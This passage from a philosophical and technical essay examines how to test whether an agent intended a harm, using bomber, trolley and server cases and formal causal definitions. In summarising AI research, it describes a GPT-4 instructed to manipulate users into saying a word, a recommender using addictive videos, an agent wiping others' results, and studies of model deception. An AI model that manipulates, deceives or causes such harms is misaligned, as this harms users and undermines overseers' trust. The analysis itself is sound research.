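Bob's insurance fire, which destroyed Alice's car, can lead to the same mistake. As Ward and colleagues point out, Bob would not burn down his garage if he were going to get the insurance money anyway. The car would then survive, but that doesn't show that he wanted to destroy it. If only the car's destruction were guaranteed, he would still have a reason to burn the garage.

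Offering a harmless alternative has the same drawback. Both of Bennett's bombers would prefer a method that kills no one. An experimenter might give the terror bomber leaflets that are sure to break the enemy's morale, and give the tactical bomber an agent on the ground who can wreck the factory when it is empty. Both men would call off their raids, so the experimenter would not learn which of them had intended the deaths.

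It would be better to tell both men that morale is about to collapse for an unrelated reason. The terror bomber then has nothing to gain from the deaths, but the tactical bomber still has a reason to destroy the factory. This works only if the collapse won't end the war, because otherwise the factory no longer matters and neither man has a reason to bomb. The tester has to replace what the harm would have contributed while leaving the act with some other possible use. The tester should first check whether an agent that caused the harm only as a side effect would still have a reason to act. If it wouldn't, an agent's decision to stop doesn't show whether it intended the harm.

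A tester can also supply too little. Suppose users who lose their results have nothing to work on for the rest of the night, which leaves the processors free for the agent's job. If the job needs free processors as well as memory, adding memory doesn't make the loss unnecessary. The agent will still restart the server, and it will look like a saboteur or a side-effect agent even though the loss is only a means.

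### What it means when the agent carries on

Suppose the tester has avoided these mistakes. The new memory is everything the loss could have provided, the agent knows about it, and it still restarts the server again and again. That is good evidence that the loss was not only a means. The result is consistent with malice, since the agent did harm it didn't need, but also with a side effect, since the agent wasn't relying on the harm. The saboteur and the side-effect agent behave identically here, but the removal version would tell them apart.

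The word "only" matters because an agent can have more than one reason to restart. The agent whose job needs both free memory and the removal of a frozen program was counting on the loss to provide the memory. When the tester installs more memory, the agent still has to clear the program, so it still restarts, with 9 against 2. The loss, which was a means in the original case, is now a side effect. The agent's decision to restart after the change is evidence of why it acts now, which may not be why it acted before.

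The agent also has to believe that the new memory will work. Suppose a means agent thinks there is an 80% chance that it will, and that if it doesn't, the job will have its usual one-in-five chance of succeeding. Leaving the server alone is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, while restarting is worth 9. The agent restarts, which is the right choice unless it is at least 87.5% confident in the memory. It is still using the loss as insurance against the memory failing, even though the tester thinks the loss is unnecessary.

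Psychologists have run into this problem in several experiments with people. Volunteers learned to press keys for two kinds of food, then ate one kind until they were supposedly sick of it. Many kept pressing for that food, and some researchers concluded that they were acting out of a habit formed after as little as one day of training. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, since they didn't have to eat it during the test and could save it for later.

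Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money, and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Of the 107 students they analysed, about two-thirds clearly changed their behaviour, and the rest showed some sensitivity to the loss. Three days of training did not make the students more habitual than one day. Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions or to say that they still liked the reward. When the team reanalysed data from two of the food experiments, the people who persisted were again those who still had an appetite for the food. The team recommends checking whether the change worked for each person, because an average can hide individual failures. Someone testing an AI agent could likewise check, in each run, whether it had registered that the new memory was there and would be enough.

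### Fixed habits

Some persistence may be habit. An agent that has learned to restart the server whenever a job stalls might do so without being influenced by what it expects this particular restart to do. It would still restart the server in the removal, guarantee and redundancy versions, which is the behavior predicted in the table for the side-effect agent.

Ashton and Franklin discuss a type of AI system that resembles this. A "model-free" agent learns by trial and error which actions tend to bring rewards, without learning to predict what each action will do. After training, it chooses an action by looking up the learned response to its situation. Because rewards shaped those responses, Ashton and Franklin suggest that we can still call the agent intentional, but only when we consider it together with the environment in which it was trained. If they are right, a tester should make the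 changes during training. For example, one copy of the agent could learn on servers where everyone's results survive a restart. If that copy never learns to restart the servers, the loss of results was probably what rewarded restarting in the original.

An agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin, shows how hard habits are to interpret. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still travelled to the end. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, did not make the journey when the coin was in front of it. Ward and colleagues infer that the first agent had not been going to the end to get the coin. That seems correct, but the agent might have been aiming for the end of the level or might simply have learned to keep going right.

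*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes two standard tests that animal researchers use to tell habits from goal-directed actions. In *contingency degradation*, after an animal learns to press a lever for food, the experimenters provide the same food whether it presses or not. This is much like the guarantee version, with a reward in place of a harm. An animal that was pressing to get the food will press less. In *devaluation*, the lever is still connected to the reward but the animal has less use for it, which is closer to the redundancy version. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers gave mice 45 minutes of free access to the flavour of liquid food they had been working for. Mice with limited training then pressed the lever less than they did after filling up on a different flavour, whereas mice acting from habit would have kept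 pressing.

Handing the agent its finished job, which was misleading as a redundancy test, is useful for detecting habits. The side-effect agent stops because it has nothing left to gain from a restart. An agent acting from a fixed habit continues, provided that whatever sets off the habit is still there, such as a warning that a program has frozen. Combined with the removal version, this distinguishes four kinds of agent:

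| Why the agent restarts | The results would survive | The job is already done |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is an end | stops | continues |
| The loss is a means | stops | stops |
| The loss is a side effect | continues | stops |
| Fixed habit | continues | continues |

The last row is the least secure. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used a version of contingency degradation in which responding prevented a reward, and the test did not reveal the habits that training should have produced. One possible explanation is that people with time to think can override a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that experiments have exposed habits more successfully when people had to respond quickly. Similarly, an AI agent that reasons at length before acting might notice that its job was done and leave the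 server alone, yet still restart it out of habit when it had less time to reason.

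## How can the test be written down for a machine?

A person can imagine a raid in which nobody dies and fill in the rest by common sense, but a computer needs a rule that specifies what to delete or hold fixed and what to compare the result with. Researchers have tried deleting the victims, deleting the harm and guaranteeing the harm, and these rules give different answers in some simple cases.

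### Deleting the victim or deleting the harm

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) described a situation as a list of logical sentences, from which a theorem-proving program could work out what would happen. To decide whether a harm was a means to a good result, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the people or objects involved in the harm. The harm was a side effect if the good result still followed, and a means if it didn't.

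They tried this on two trolley cases. In one, the agent throws a switch to save two people, and the trolley kills a third person on the other track. In the other, the agent stops the trolley by pushing the third person in front of it. Without the third person, the switch would still save the two, but there would be nobody to push. The program therefore permitted the switch and rejected the push. It checked this condition in less than half a second in each case.

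Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and admit that it stops being intuitive when the two effects involve the same object. Their example is breaking a window with a bat. If we delete the bat and the window, nothing breaks, but only because there is no window left to break. The answer is right in this case, but the same reasoning gives a wrong answer in the stuck-program version of the server case. The harm there is that results vanish from the server, and the goal is to run a job on it. If we delete the server, the job can't run, so the loss looks like a means.

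The rule also fails when the victim is an obstacle to the agent's goal, a case they don't discuss. Louis planted a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stood between him and an inheritance. If Rufus had never existed, Louis would have inherited without the bomb, so the rule classifies Rufus's death as a side effect. It makes the same mistake with the server, which would have had plenty of free memory if the other users' results had never existed. Imagining that the victim never existed works for harms like the push, where the agent uses someone, but not for harms that remove an obstacle.

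Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, avoided both problems by deleting the harm and leaving the victim in place. Their rule is for automated planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. An effect is a means if deleting it from some of the plan's actions would stop the plan from reaching its goal. If Rufus is still alive after the explosion, Louis doesn't inherit, so the death was a means. This is the removal version of the test, but it checks whether the plan would still work, not whether an agent would still choose it.

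The word "some" is needed because several actions can produce the same effect. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Deleting the light from only one of these actions leaves the object visible, so we have to delete it from both to see that the light was a means. But deleting an effect from every action doesn't always work. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, while removing one changes it.

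A planner may therefore have to check every combination of actions, and twenty actions that each cause the same harm have more than a million combinations. Lindner and colleagues proved that the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the plan's length. This worst case may matter little in practice, since few plans contain that many actions causing the same harm.

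Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketched a rule for planners that needs less computation and uses only the order of events. It counts an effect as a means to a later effect if an action that required the first effect came before the action that produced the later one. Lindner and colleagues object that different actions can serve different parts of a goal. If a household robot wipes a disk, installs a program on it and then waters the plants, the rule counts the wiped disk as a means to watering the plants.

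Lindner and colleagues' own rule leaves out what the agent would otherwise have done. In one of their examples, the harm will happen anyway and the agent would reach its goal by doing nothing. The harm still counts as a means, because the plan fails if the harm is deleted from the agent's one action. The rule correctly identifies how the plan works, but it can't explain why an agent would choose that plan.

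Govindarajulu and Bringsjord thought this further information had to come from inside the system. They imagined two self-driving cars that each had to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one had learned to like killing dogs. They concluded that nobody can verify a complete black box, and that a system must at least expose its intentions and the prohibitions it recognises. They also denied that intentions can always be derived from what an agent values, because most people would value winning a million dollars but don't intend to win it.

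They listed another condition for double effect, which was that the agent would rather be in a situation where it didn't have to act. They left it out of their formal version because the counterfactual reasoning was too hard to compute. That condition wouldn't have separated Bennett's two bombers, because both would prefer to win without killing anyone.

### What would the agent have done instead?

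Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner derive intention from an agent's values and beliefs together, which resolves the million-dollar example. They assume that the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, meaning the highest average value given its beliefs. They use the guarantee version of the test, in which the agent intends to affect a variable if some other act would be at least as good as the chosen one once that variable was guaranteed to take the value the chosen act would give it.

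A second step identifies which outcome the agent intended. A surgeon removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the intended outcome is the best one the agent thought the act might produce.

The test's result depends on which other acts we compare with the chosen one. In the paper's example, Daniel can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and either programme costs 1 to run, so the first is worth 8 and the second 6, and he picks the first. If the 5 schools were going to get their money regardless, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 and the first still 8, so he would switch. Because guaranteeing the schools' money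 is enough to make him switch, the definition implies that he intended to help only the schools.

That result is plainly wrong, and we can avoid it by comparing the first programme with doing nothing. Doing nothing would be worth 5 if the schools were guaranteed, 4 if the clinics were, and 9 if both were. Only the last is at least 8, so Daniel intended to help both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the investigator choose a *reference set* of alternatives. They usually favour doing nothing or doing what people would expect, sometimes adding the morally best act, and they accept that people may disagree about which set is right.

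The reason an agent did something often depends on which alternative the action is compared with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he took it for both reasons. Compared with another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he took it only to impress his girlfriend. Likewise, suppose an agent cuts the power to a server when an ordinary restart would have preserved everyone's results. Its goal of finishing the job may explain why it didn't wait, but not why it rejected the restart. An investigator should state which comparison is meant and include any harmless alternative the agent knew about.

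### Minimal sets of outcomes

Guaranteeing one outcome at a time gives the wrong answer when an agent has several reasons for acting. Suppose Louis also wants Sibella dead, and each death is worth 50 to him. With the same one-in-ten risk of jail as before, planting the bomb is worth 50 + 50 − 20 = 80. If Rufus is going to die anyway, staying at home is worth only 50, so Louis still plants the bomb. He also plants it if Sibella is going to die anyway, so testing one death at a time wrongly suggests that he intended neither.

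Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by guaranteeing sets of outcomes. If both deaths are certain, staying at home is worth 100, and Louis stays at home. The set must also be *minimal*, meaning that no smaller set inside it would have been enough. Without this requirement, we could add any side effect to a set that already worked. When Louis wants only Rufus dead, guaranteeing both deaths would keep him at home, but guaranteeing Rufus's death alone would too. Sibella's death is therefore not part of a minimal set.

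Ward and colleagues use minimal sets for the same purpose in the case of Alice's donation. Giving costs her 10 and brings three benefits worth 6 each, so it is worth 8 overall. Keeping her money would be worth 6 if one benefit were guaranteed and 12 if two were, so guaranteeing any two is enough to make keeping it the better choice. The minimal sets are the three pairs of benefits, and each benefit belongs to two of them, so all three count as intended. The newsletter belongs to no minimal set, because removing it from a sufficient set leaves a set that is still sufficient.

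Minimal sets can still leave out a reason that was too weak to tip the agent's choice. Suppose clearing a frozen program is worth 10 to the software agent, the memory freed by wiping the other users' results is worth 1, and restarting costs 2. Restarting is worth 10 + 1 − 2 = 9. If the frozen program were going to clear by itself, waiting would be worth 10, so that change alone would stop the agent from restarting. The loss of the results is therefore in no minimal set, and the agent did not intend it on this definition. Yet if the results were going to survive, restarting would be worth 8 instead of 9, so the agent would have "some reason" not to restart, in Kamm's wording. Kamm's answer seems better if the agent was counting on the extra memory.

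Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a related problem that Sander Beckers pointed out to them. A student values good grades at 10, the job they lead to at 10, and studying at −1. If her grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, so she could have both without studying. The grades alone therefore form a minimal set, and the job belongs to no minimal set, although she was studying for both. Adding a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment solves this, so the result depends partly on which variables the modeller includes.

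### Ward and colleagues' definition

Ward and colleagues put these ideas into a *structural causal influence model*, which is a causal model with three kinds of variable: decisions, utilities (the things the agent values) and chance variables, which cover everything else. The agent follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing its decision from what it has observed. It intentionally causes an outcome if there is an alternative policy for which the following holds:

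E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU_(Y_π|W)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- **π** is the policy that the agent followed, and **π̂** is an alternative from the reference set.
- **ΣU** is the sum of everything the agent values.
- **E_π** and **E_π̂** are averages over the ways that chance events could turn out, if the agent follows π or π̂.
- **Y** is a set of variables that includes the one we are asking about.
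- **W** lists, for each variable in Y, the *settings* in which we guarantee its outcome. A setting is one complete way that all the chance events could turn out.
- **Y_π|W** means that, in those settings, the variables in Y take the values that π would have given them, whatever the agent does.

The left side is the value of what the agent did, and the right side is the value of the alternative if the outcomes in question would happen anyway. As with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Y and W may not include anything unnecessary.

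In the full-memory version of the server case, π is restarting and π̂ is waiting. The left side of the inequality is 9. The right side is 10, the value of waiting when the loss of the results is guaranteed, so the inequality holds. Without any guarantee, waiting is worth only 2, so the guarantee is necessary and the agent intended the loss. In the stuck-program version, waiting is still worth 2 when the loss is guaranteed, and 9 ≤ 2 is false. In Bob's fire case, the inequality holds for the insurance money but not for Alice's car.

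Settings are there to exclude luck. Ward and colleagues describe a spy who sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a signal never arrives and a submarine chooses the minefield at random, the spy didn't intentionally cause that choice.

The same condition has an odd consequence in the server example. Waiting gave the agent's job a one-in-five chance, so we can picture five equally likely nights and suppose that the other users would have cleared out their results in time on one of them. To make waiting as good as restarting, we have to guarantee the loss on all four other nights, since guaranteeing it on three gives only 10 × 4/5 = 8. Guaranteeing it on the fifth night adds nothing, so W excludes that night. The agent still wiped everyone's results that night, but by this definition it didn't intentionally cause the loss. Yet it couldn't tell the nights apart, and it restarted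 the server for the same reason on each of them. To know why it acted, we should group settings that it couldn't distinguish.

Tying intention to settings also fixes a problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second step, which looks for the best possible outcome. Ward and colleagues imagine a video recommender that gains utility when its user keeps watching. It can hold the user's attention with addictive videos. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is even better for the recommender but beyond its control. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep, because that is the best outcome. On Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the watching that its addictive videos produce, but not the "watching" that happens while the user sleeps. They also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an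 outcome only if, according to its own model of the world, its decision caused that outcome.

### Ruling out intentions from the diagram

The diagram can rule out some intentions without anyone assigning numbers. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if arrows in the diagram lead from its decision to the outcome, and from the outcome to something it values. Bob's decision leads to the insurance money and to the ruined car, but only the money leads to his utility. In the stuck-program version, no arrow runs from the lost results to the finished job. If the diagram is right and the agent cares only about its job, it can't have intended the loss.

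The same path, from decision to outcome to utility, is the criterion for an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has this incentive over a variable if it would matter to the agent to control that variable separately from everything else its decision affects. The incentive concerns what the best policies would gain or lose from such control, whereas intention concerns why the agent chose the policy it did. Designers can use the shared criterion to look for dangerous paths in a diagram before they have an agent to observe.

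A path in the diagram makes an intention possible but doesn't prove it. Suppose Bob likes Alice, so that her ruined car is worth −2 to him and the insurance money 10, which adds an arrow from the car to his utility. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, burning the garage would be worth 8 to him and leaving it alone −2. He would still burn it, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. The diagram can therefore be used to rule out intended harm when an agent is indifferent to its victims, but not when it cares about them, because caring adds an arrow.

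A single path can also contain several possible aims. In the sports example from *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, exercise makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which makes them live longer. It may also win them medals. An investigator who guesses that someone exercises to be fit may be wrong, because the aim could instead be weight loss, a longer life or medals. Guaranteeing each outcome separately can help narrow down the aim. If a drug were sure to prolong her life, a person who wanted only to lose weight would keep exercising, but a person who wanted only a longer life would not.

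### From the agent's beliefs to its behaviour

To check the inequality, we have to know what the agent believes and values, and for most AI systems we don't. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition, *behavioural intention*, which doesn't require us to know the agent's utilities. We fix an outcome in the agent's real environment at the value its policy would have produced, and see whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the outcome was part of what it intended. The requirement to use minimal sets still applies.

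The behavioural definition provably agrees with the original, subjective one under two assumptions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it chooses the best policy after every possible intervention as well as in its usual environment. It must also depart from the alternative policy only when doing so gives it strictly higher utility.

The proof relies on the fact that guaranteeing what a policy would have produced anyway doesn't change the policy's value to the agent. Restarting the server is worth 9 to the means agent whether or not a midnight clean-up will delete the results. If the agent switches to waiting once it learns of the clean-up, waiting must now be worth at least 9, because the agent always chooses the best policy. The inequality therefore holds, and the agent subjectively intended the loss.

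Now suppose the inequality holds, so that waiting, with the loss guaranteed, is at least as good as restarting. If waiting is better, an optimal agent has to switch to it. If the two are equally good, an optimal agent could do either, and we need the second assumption to conclude that it will wait. They would be equally good if restarting carried no penalty, because both would then be worth 10. An agent that restarted anyway would have intended the loss, but its choice would not have shown this.

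Real agents meet these assumptions only roughly. An agent that overlooks a notice about the clean-up, or sometimes chooses the worse option, is not robustly optimal. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, under their behavioural definition, a very broad range of systems can count as having intentions, since the definition requires only a change in behaviour. They also acknowledge that it fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. The investigator and the agent must also share a causal model. If the agent thinks that the clean-up will damage the server, it may change its policy for a reason unrelated to the results.

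The number of sets is another obstacle. Ten possible outcomes can form 1,023 sets, even before we consider the settings. Ward and colleagues admit that they could not feasibly check them all for the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin in front of it. The agent's behaviour showed only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself, so it could still have been one of several reasons.

### The GPT-4 demonstrations

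Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural definition on GPT-4, a language model long since surpassed by newer ones. They used single conversations as illustrations, and judged whether the model had changed its policy by checking whether the meaning of its answer had changed.

In their best-known experiment, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, GPT-4 agreed and stopped hinting, but if the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. Ward and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

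This is a reasonable check of the method, because the right answer was already known from the instruction. But once the user says "banana", the task is finished. Stopping at that point shows what the end was, but not which effects were means and which were side effects, as with the software agent that receives its completed job.

Another conversation did include a means. GPT-4 learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed "monkey" first. After the user said "monkey", GPT-4 moved on to "banana". But the user said "monkey" in response to GPT-4's hint, so GPT-4's plan had worked and nobody had guaranteed the outcome. A better test would start with a user who has already said "monkey" and check whether GPT-4 skips trying to get the user to say it.

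In the most informative example, GPT-4 was not instructed to pursue a goal. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 replied that the user should call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is some evidence that GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to get the user to seek help. The method is less reliable when the added sentence might do more than guarantee an outcome. In one translation request, for example, mentioning explosives made GPT-4 refuse.

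### Work since 2024

Some later researchers have adopted Ward and colleagues' definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* uses it so that accidentally misleading someone doesn't count as deception, but assesses intent at the level of design, where an outcome is intentional if the algorithm was structured as it is in order to cause it. This may be useful for regulating developers, but it doesn't establish why a trained agent acted as it did, since an agent can learn to pursue something its designers never had in mind.

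Other work infers intention from patterns of behaviour without guaranteeing any outcome. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) gives language models pairs of equally difficult questions, one about a linked list and one about a broken linked list. It treats a tendency to complete paths as an intention to deceive by fabrication, and a tendency to break them as an intention to deceive by concealment. A second measure compares a model's answer to a complex question with its answer to a simpler one that depends on the same missing link. If the two answers are inconsistent, there is good reason to suspect that the first didn't reflect what the model had worked out. But a consistent lean towards one kind of answer could be a habit rather than an intention, and neither measure shows what the model would have gained from being believed.

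*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, scores how much agency a system had in a situation. It also scores how strongly the system's behaviour points towards an outcome, and calls this second score the *intention quotient*. If the agency score is too low, or the quotient falls between two thresholds, the method gives no verdict. Instead, it generates similar scenarios and averages the scores across them. This is better than forcing a yes or no when the evidence is insufficient. The choice of scenarios matters, though, because the tactical bomber will kill civilians in nearly every raid that resembles the original. Only scenarios that separate destroying the factory from killing civilians can show that he wasn't aiming at the deaths.

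*Propensity Inference* (2026) measures how 12 features of a scenario affect the behaviour of 23 language models. The features include threats, conflicting goals, oversight and whether the action would be effective. The paper estimates how much each feature matters instead of checking whether a single answer changes, which suits systems that don't behave the same way every time. But most of these features are circumstances in which a model acts, not results it might be acting to achieve. If a model behaves better under oversight, we learn that oversight affects it, but not which effects of its bad behaviour it intended.

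In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a broader measure. They would score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, and use the average to decide how much oversight it needs. In their example, an assistant that drafts contracts might score about 3.0 and so need a lawyer's approval for important clauses. They present the method as an unvalidated proposal. Even a validated score would describe how purposeful a system is in general, so the software agent could get the same score in the full-memory and stuck-program versions, though it intends the loss in only one of them.

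The closest of these to the redundancy version of the test is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). It put a language-model agent in a grid where a locked door blocked the way to its goal. The agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. In another version there was no door, but the useless key still systematically influenced what the agent did. When an agent carries on in the redundancy version, the usual explanations are that the thing is an end or a side effect, and neither is convincing for a useless key. The agent may have treated a key as something to collect, and a tester who saw only the version without a door could mistake that for a goal.

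## Did the agent intend the harm, or only something very close to it?

Every version of the test needs a description of the harm. On the shared server, we described it as "the other users lose their results." In the full-memory version, though, the agent needs the results out of memory only until its job finishes in the morning. We concluded that it intended the loss because it stopped when the server reloaded the results straight after the restart. But it would have gone ahead if the server had reloaded them at noon the next day. So perhaps it intended only to clear the memory overnight, and merely foresaw that the users would never get their work back.

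An agent can often claim that it intended only something slightly short of the harm, because that would have served its purpose just as well. Philosophers call this the closeness problem.

### The cave, the surgeon and the bomber

*Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) reprints the philosopher Philippa Foot's classic statement of the problem. A fat man leading a party of explorers out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth. Flood water is rising behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. Suppose they use it and then explain, "We didn't want to kill him ... only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought that believers in double effect would be right to reject this excuse. They would want to say that anything very close to what we literally aim at counts as part of our aim, but she admitted that they would have trouble saying how close it must be.

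Foot's other example is a surgeon who crushes the skull of an unborn child to save a woman in labour. Many Catholic moralists condemn this operation but permit the removal of a cancerous womb, although the child dies either way. They say that the surgeon intends the death only when he crushes the skull. Bennett applied his test to this case. If the surgeon had believed that the child would survive, he would have had the same reason to operate, because he needed only to change the shape of its head. By that standard the death is a side effect of both operations, and Bennett accepted this result. He thought that anyone who wanted to condemn the skull-crushing needed a different reason.

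Sometimes the difference between the harm and what the agent intended is in how the agent describes the victim. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, someone agrees to sneak into a zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. He pleads that he intended only to kill a mammal, since it made no difference to him that this one was human.

Bennett's strongest case is the terror bomber, whose intention to kill had seemed beyond dispute. The argument runs as follows:

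1. Intentions depend on beliefs, and nobody can have a belief about a particular event that hasn't happened yet, so the bomber can intend only a kind of event, such as civilians dying, and not those very deaths.
2. A dead body is inoperative for a while, and it is also inoperative for ever after.
3. People intend a combination of two things only if they intend each of them.
4. The bomber needs the bodies to be inoperative until the enemy has believed for long enough that the people are dead. If he thought that they would all recover after the war, he would have just as much reason to bomb them. He therefore doesn't intend them to be inoperative for ever after.
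5. So he doesn't intend them to die.

The first step is that, on Bennett's view, the bomber couldn't have intended the particular event that was the death, only an event with certain features, and we can ask separately whether the bomber intended each feature. This answers the objection that a death is a single event, which happens at one minute past noon and can't be divided into a temporary part and a permanent part.

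The third step looks more doubtful, although ordinary speech supports it. Beddor and Goldstein point out in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* that it would be very strange to say that Ana intends to ski at Zermatt and Chamonix this winter but doesn't intend to ski at Chamonix. They also describe exceptions, such as that the police may intend to arrest whoever committed a murder without intending that there should have been a murder. But the police have no control over whether the murder happened, whereas the bomber controls whether the civilians are alive after the war.

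Bennett supports dividing up intentions in this way mainly with an example in which nobody dies. A politician breaks up a trade union to stop it from calling a strike in December. He is sure it will never recover, but he would have been just as keen to act if he had expected it to be flourishing again in January. It seems right to say that he intended to put the union out of action for a month and merely foresaw its permanent collapse. The terror bomber's reasoning has the same structure. If we refuse to divide "for ever" into "for a while" and "thereafter", we can say that the bomber intended his victims' deaths, but we must also say that the politician intended the union's permanent collapse, which seems wrong.

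Pointing out that the civilians have no chance of recovering doesn't help, because the tactical bomber is equally certain that civilians will die. If certainty were enough for intention, he would intend their deaths too. Bennett thought these results were absurd, and much worse for the idea of an intended means than a few borderline cases would be.

### Did the deaths create the appearance of death?

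Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replies that Bennett has misdescribed the bomber's plan, and leaves both the test and the doctrine of double effect unchanged. Delaney agrees that the bomber needs only a convincing scene of slaughter, but something has to produce that scene. This bomber makes people look dead by killing them, rather than by using holograms or mind-altering drugs, so their deaths are a means to the appearance of death, which is a means to lower morale.

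William FitzPatrick makes the same reply in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* (2006). He adds that the bomber might be just as happy if, by some miracle, the bombs only knocked everyone out, but that this shows only that the bomber didn't want the deaths for their own sake. He concludes that such counterfactual questions don't settle whether the deaths were a means to the bomber's end.

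Bennett's third reading rules out such a miracle if the scene of slaughter depends on the deaths, so the disagreement is over whether it does, and an ordinary bombing raid can be described either way. Let D stand for the deaths and S for the scene. If the deaths create the scene, then S = D, and setting D to 0 also removes the scene, so the bomber intended the deaths. Suppose instead that the bombs cause injuries, I, which separately cause the scene and the deaths (S = I and D = I). Setting D to 0 then leaves the scene in place, so the deaths are a side effect.

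FitzPatrick sees that the bomber could admit he intended the bombs to affect people badly enough to make them look dead, and still deny that he intended to kill or even harm them. FitzPatrick considers this sophistry but grants that a proper answer needs an account of closeness.

The philosopher Mark Johnston devised a case in which the deaths contribute nothing to the enemy's surrender. As Delaney describes it, the enemy is in an impregnable fortress and can see the outside world only on video screens, which show whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. The other side detonates some, and the enemy surrenders. The screens show the explosions but not the deaths, so we can't say that killing the civilians was the way to make them appear dead.

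### Changing the test

Other philosophers keep the doctrine but add to the test, so that a person who intends one thing can also count as intending a harm closely tied to it. The legal philosopher Charles Fried held that nobody can intend to stab a man, crush him or blow him to atoms without intending to harm him, because these things "just are harming him". Bennett considered two interpretations of "are". Fried might mean that stabbing someone is by definition harming him, just as suing someone is by definition using the law, but this is false. Or he might mean that this particular stabbing and this particular harming are the same act. Many philosophers would accept that, but it doesn't settle what the person intended. If a man kills his wife by pulling a trigger, the pulling and the killing may be the same act, yet he may have intended to pull the trigger without intending to kill her.

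Fried could reply that the husband didn't know what would happen when he pulled the trigger. *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* (Simon Fitzpatrick, 2014) discusses an objection that this reply wouldn't answer. A bystander who switches a runaway trolley away from five people knows that it will kill one person on the other track. She doesn't have to do anything else to kill him, so throwing the switch is killing him, just as crushing the skull is killing the child. If this identity between acts were enough for intention, she would intend his death, and double effect could no longer treat it as a side effect.

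Gilbert Harman suggested a more modest change. Someone may expect an act to have two effects but think of them only together, never considering that one might happen without the other. Harman argued that we shouldn't say such a person intends one effect and not the other, even if he would have acted for the sake of that one alone.

This seems right, and it probably covers most bombers. Bennett replied that it doesn't help much, because an agent can draw the distinction very easily. An arsonist who burns down his building for the insurance needs it to be in ruins only until the company pays. He only has to imagine the building reassembling itself afterwards, even without believing that it could, and he no longer intends its permanent destruction. Just hearing the test question might give him the idea. It would be strange if a bomber could stop intending to kill people by imagining their recovery.

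FitzPatrick offers the most carefully developed account of closeness. He asks whether what the agent admits to intending causes the harm or partly constitutes it. Turning the trolley causes a death further down the track, whereas the cave explorer's being blown to bits is what his being killed in that way consists in. FitzPatrick calls this second relation *constitutive*, and holds that anyone who intends a state of affairs also intends any harm it is known to constitute. He is comparing states of affairs, not acts, so he can agree that throwing the switch is killing the man on the track and still deny that the bystander intends his death.

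He excludes relations that exist only by convention. Suppose a university refuses financial aid to any student with an F. A teacher who gives a failing student an F can intend the grade without intending the loss of aid, because the university made the rule and the teacher may dislike it. The connection between a crushed skull and death does not depend on any such rule.

FitzPatrick's account works well for the cave and surgeon cases. It can also allow that the politician doesn't intend the union's collapse, since FitzPatrick treats the collapse as a separate, later event. For the same reason, a woman who cuts an attacker on Monday to distract him doesn't intend his death if he bleeds to death on Tuesday. FitzPatrick accepts that some cases in between will be unclear, but says we can still tell the clear cases apart, just as we can tell day from night despite dusk.

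But FitzPatrick's account makes intention depend on things that have little to do with the agent's reasons. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994), a person's only defence against a lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Some followers of Aquinas would say that the defender can intend only to incapacitate the attacker. On FitzPatrick's account, whether he can intend only that seems to depend on how long the attacker takes to die, even though the defender's plan could be the same either way. If the attacker dies at once, his being burned constitutes his being killed, but if he dies the next day, it only causes his death.

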